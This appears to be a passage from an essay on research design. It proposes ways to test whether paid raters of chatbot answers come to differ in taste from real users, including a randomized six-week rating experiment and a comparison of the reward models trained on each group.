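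Finally, a developer could check its raters against a small random sample of its users, because unlike most researchers it has a list of the people it wants to sample. If 100 users judged one pair, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size could expose a serious mismatch, such as raters picking an answer 64% of the time when only 40% of users would, but not a small one. The developer would have to pay people well and send reminders, because users who ignore the invitation may have different tastes from those who accept.

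A small sample of users' ratings might help correct the larger dataset. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used as few as 100 human responses to bring estimates from AI-simulated survey answers to within 5% of the truth. A developer could similarly measure the gap between raters and users on some pairs and use it to adjust the raters' judgments on the rest. But raters may favor length in recipes and dislike it in jokes, so the same correction wouldn't work for every task.

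### An experiment with new raters

None of these changes would show whether rating work itself alters people's taste. To find out, a developer could recruit 1,000 people who have never rated AI answers and rarely take surveys. Everyone would first judge a set of answer pairs and agree to take either of two jobs. The developer would then randomly assign half to compare chatbot answers ten hours a week for six weeks, without guidelines or grades. The other half would transcribe recordings for the same hours and pay. At the median speed in *JudgmentBench*, each rater would make about 1,900 comparisons.

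Both groups would judge the same new pairs a week after the work ended. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* explains why the delay matters. In its short experiments, people made their choices right after the conversation, so the researchers worried that they had captured only a passing reaction. They therefore ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation with an AI.

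Some of the test pairs should differ only in length or formatting. Others should contain a factual error in the more polished answer, to separate a change in taste from an improvement in skill. The developer should invite everyone to the final test, including people who quit, because those who found rating tedious might otherwise drop out of only one group. A bonus would help, though a six-week job would probably need a larger one than the $10 that *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offered for completing 12 sessions over three weeks.

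With 500 people in each group and 40 formatting pairs per person, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points in how often people choose the formatted answer. This assumes that their underlying rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. At $20 an hour, wages would total $1.2 million. Half of that would buy more than 900,000 comparisons, which a large developer might have paid for anyway.

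The developer would then train one reward model on each group's choices in the final test, using the same starting model and the same pairs. The developer would test how well each model predicts the choices of a random sample of the chatbot's users on new pairs. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the developer could shuffle people between the groups and retrain the models several times.

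| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The raters' taste shifts, and their reward model predicts users' choices less well | Rating work makes people less like users, and the reward model learns the difference |
| The raters' taste shifts, but both models predict users equally well | Rating work changes people, but not enough to matter for training |
| The raters catch more errors, but their taste doesn't shift | Practice improves skill, which is a reason to keep veterans |
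| The groups choose alike, and the margin of error rules out a shift of three points | Six weeks of rating has little effect on taste |
| Both groups differ from users from the start | The people who sign up are unusual, whatever the work does to them |

A third group could rate under the developer's usual guidelines, with regular grading. If only that group changed, the cause would be the instructions rather than practice. Six weeks is too short to measure what five years of rating would do, but short tests every two weeks would show whether any change was still growing. The developer should also publish its three-point threshold and list of traits before the work begins, so that it can't pick out chance results afterwards.
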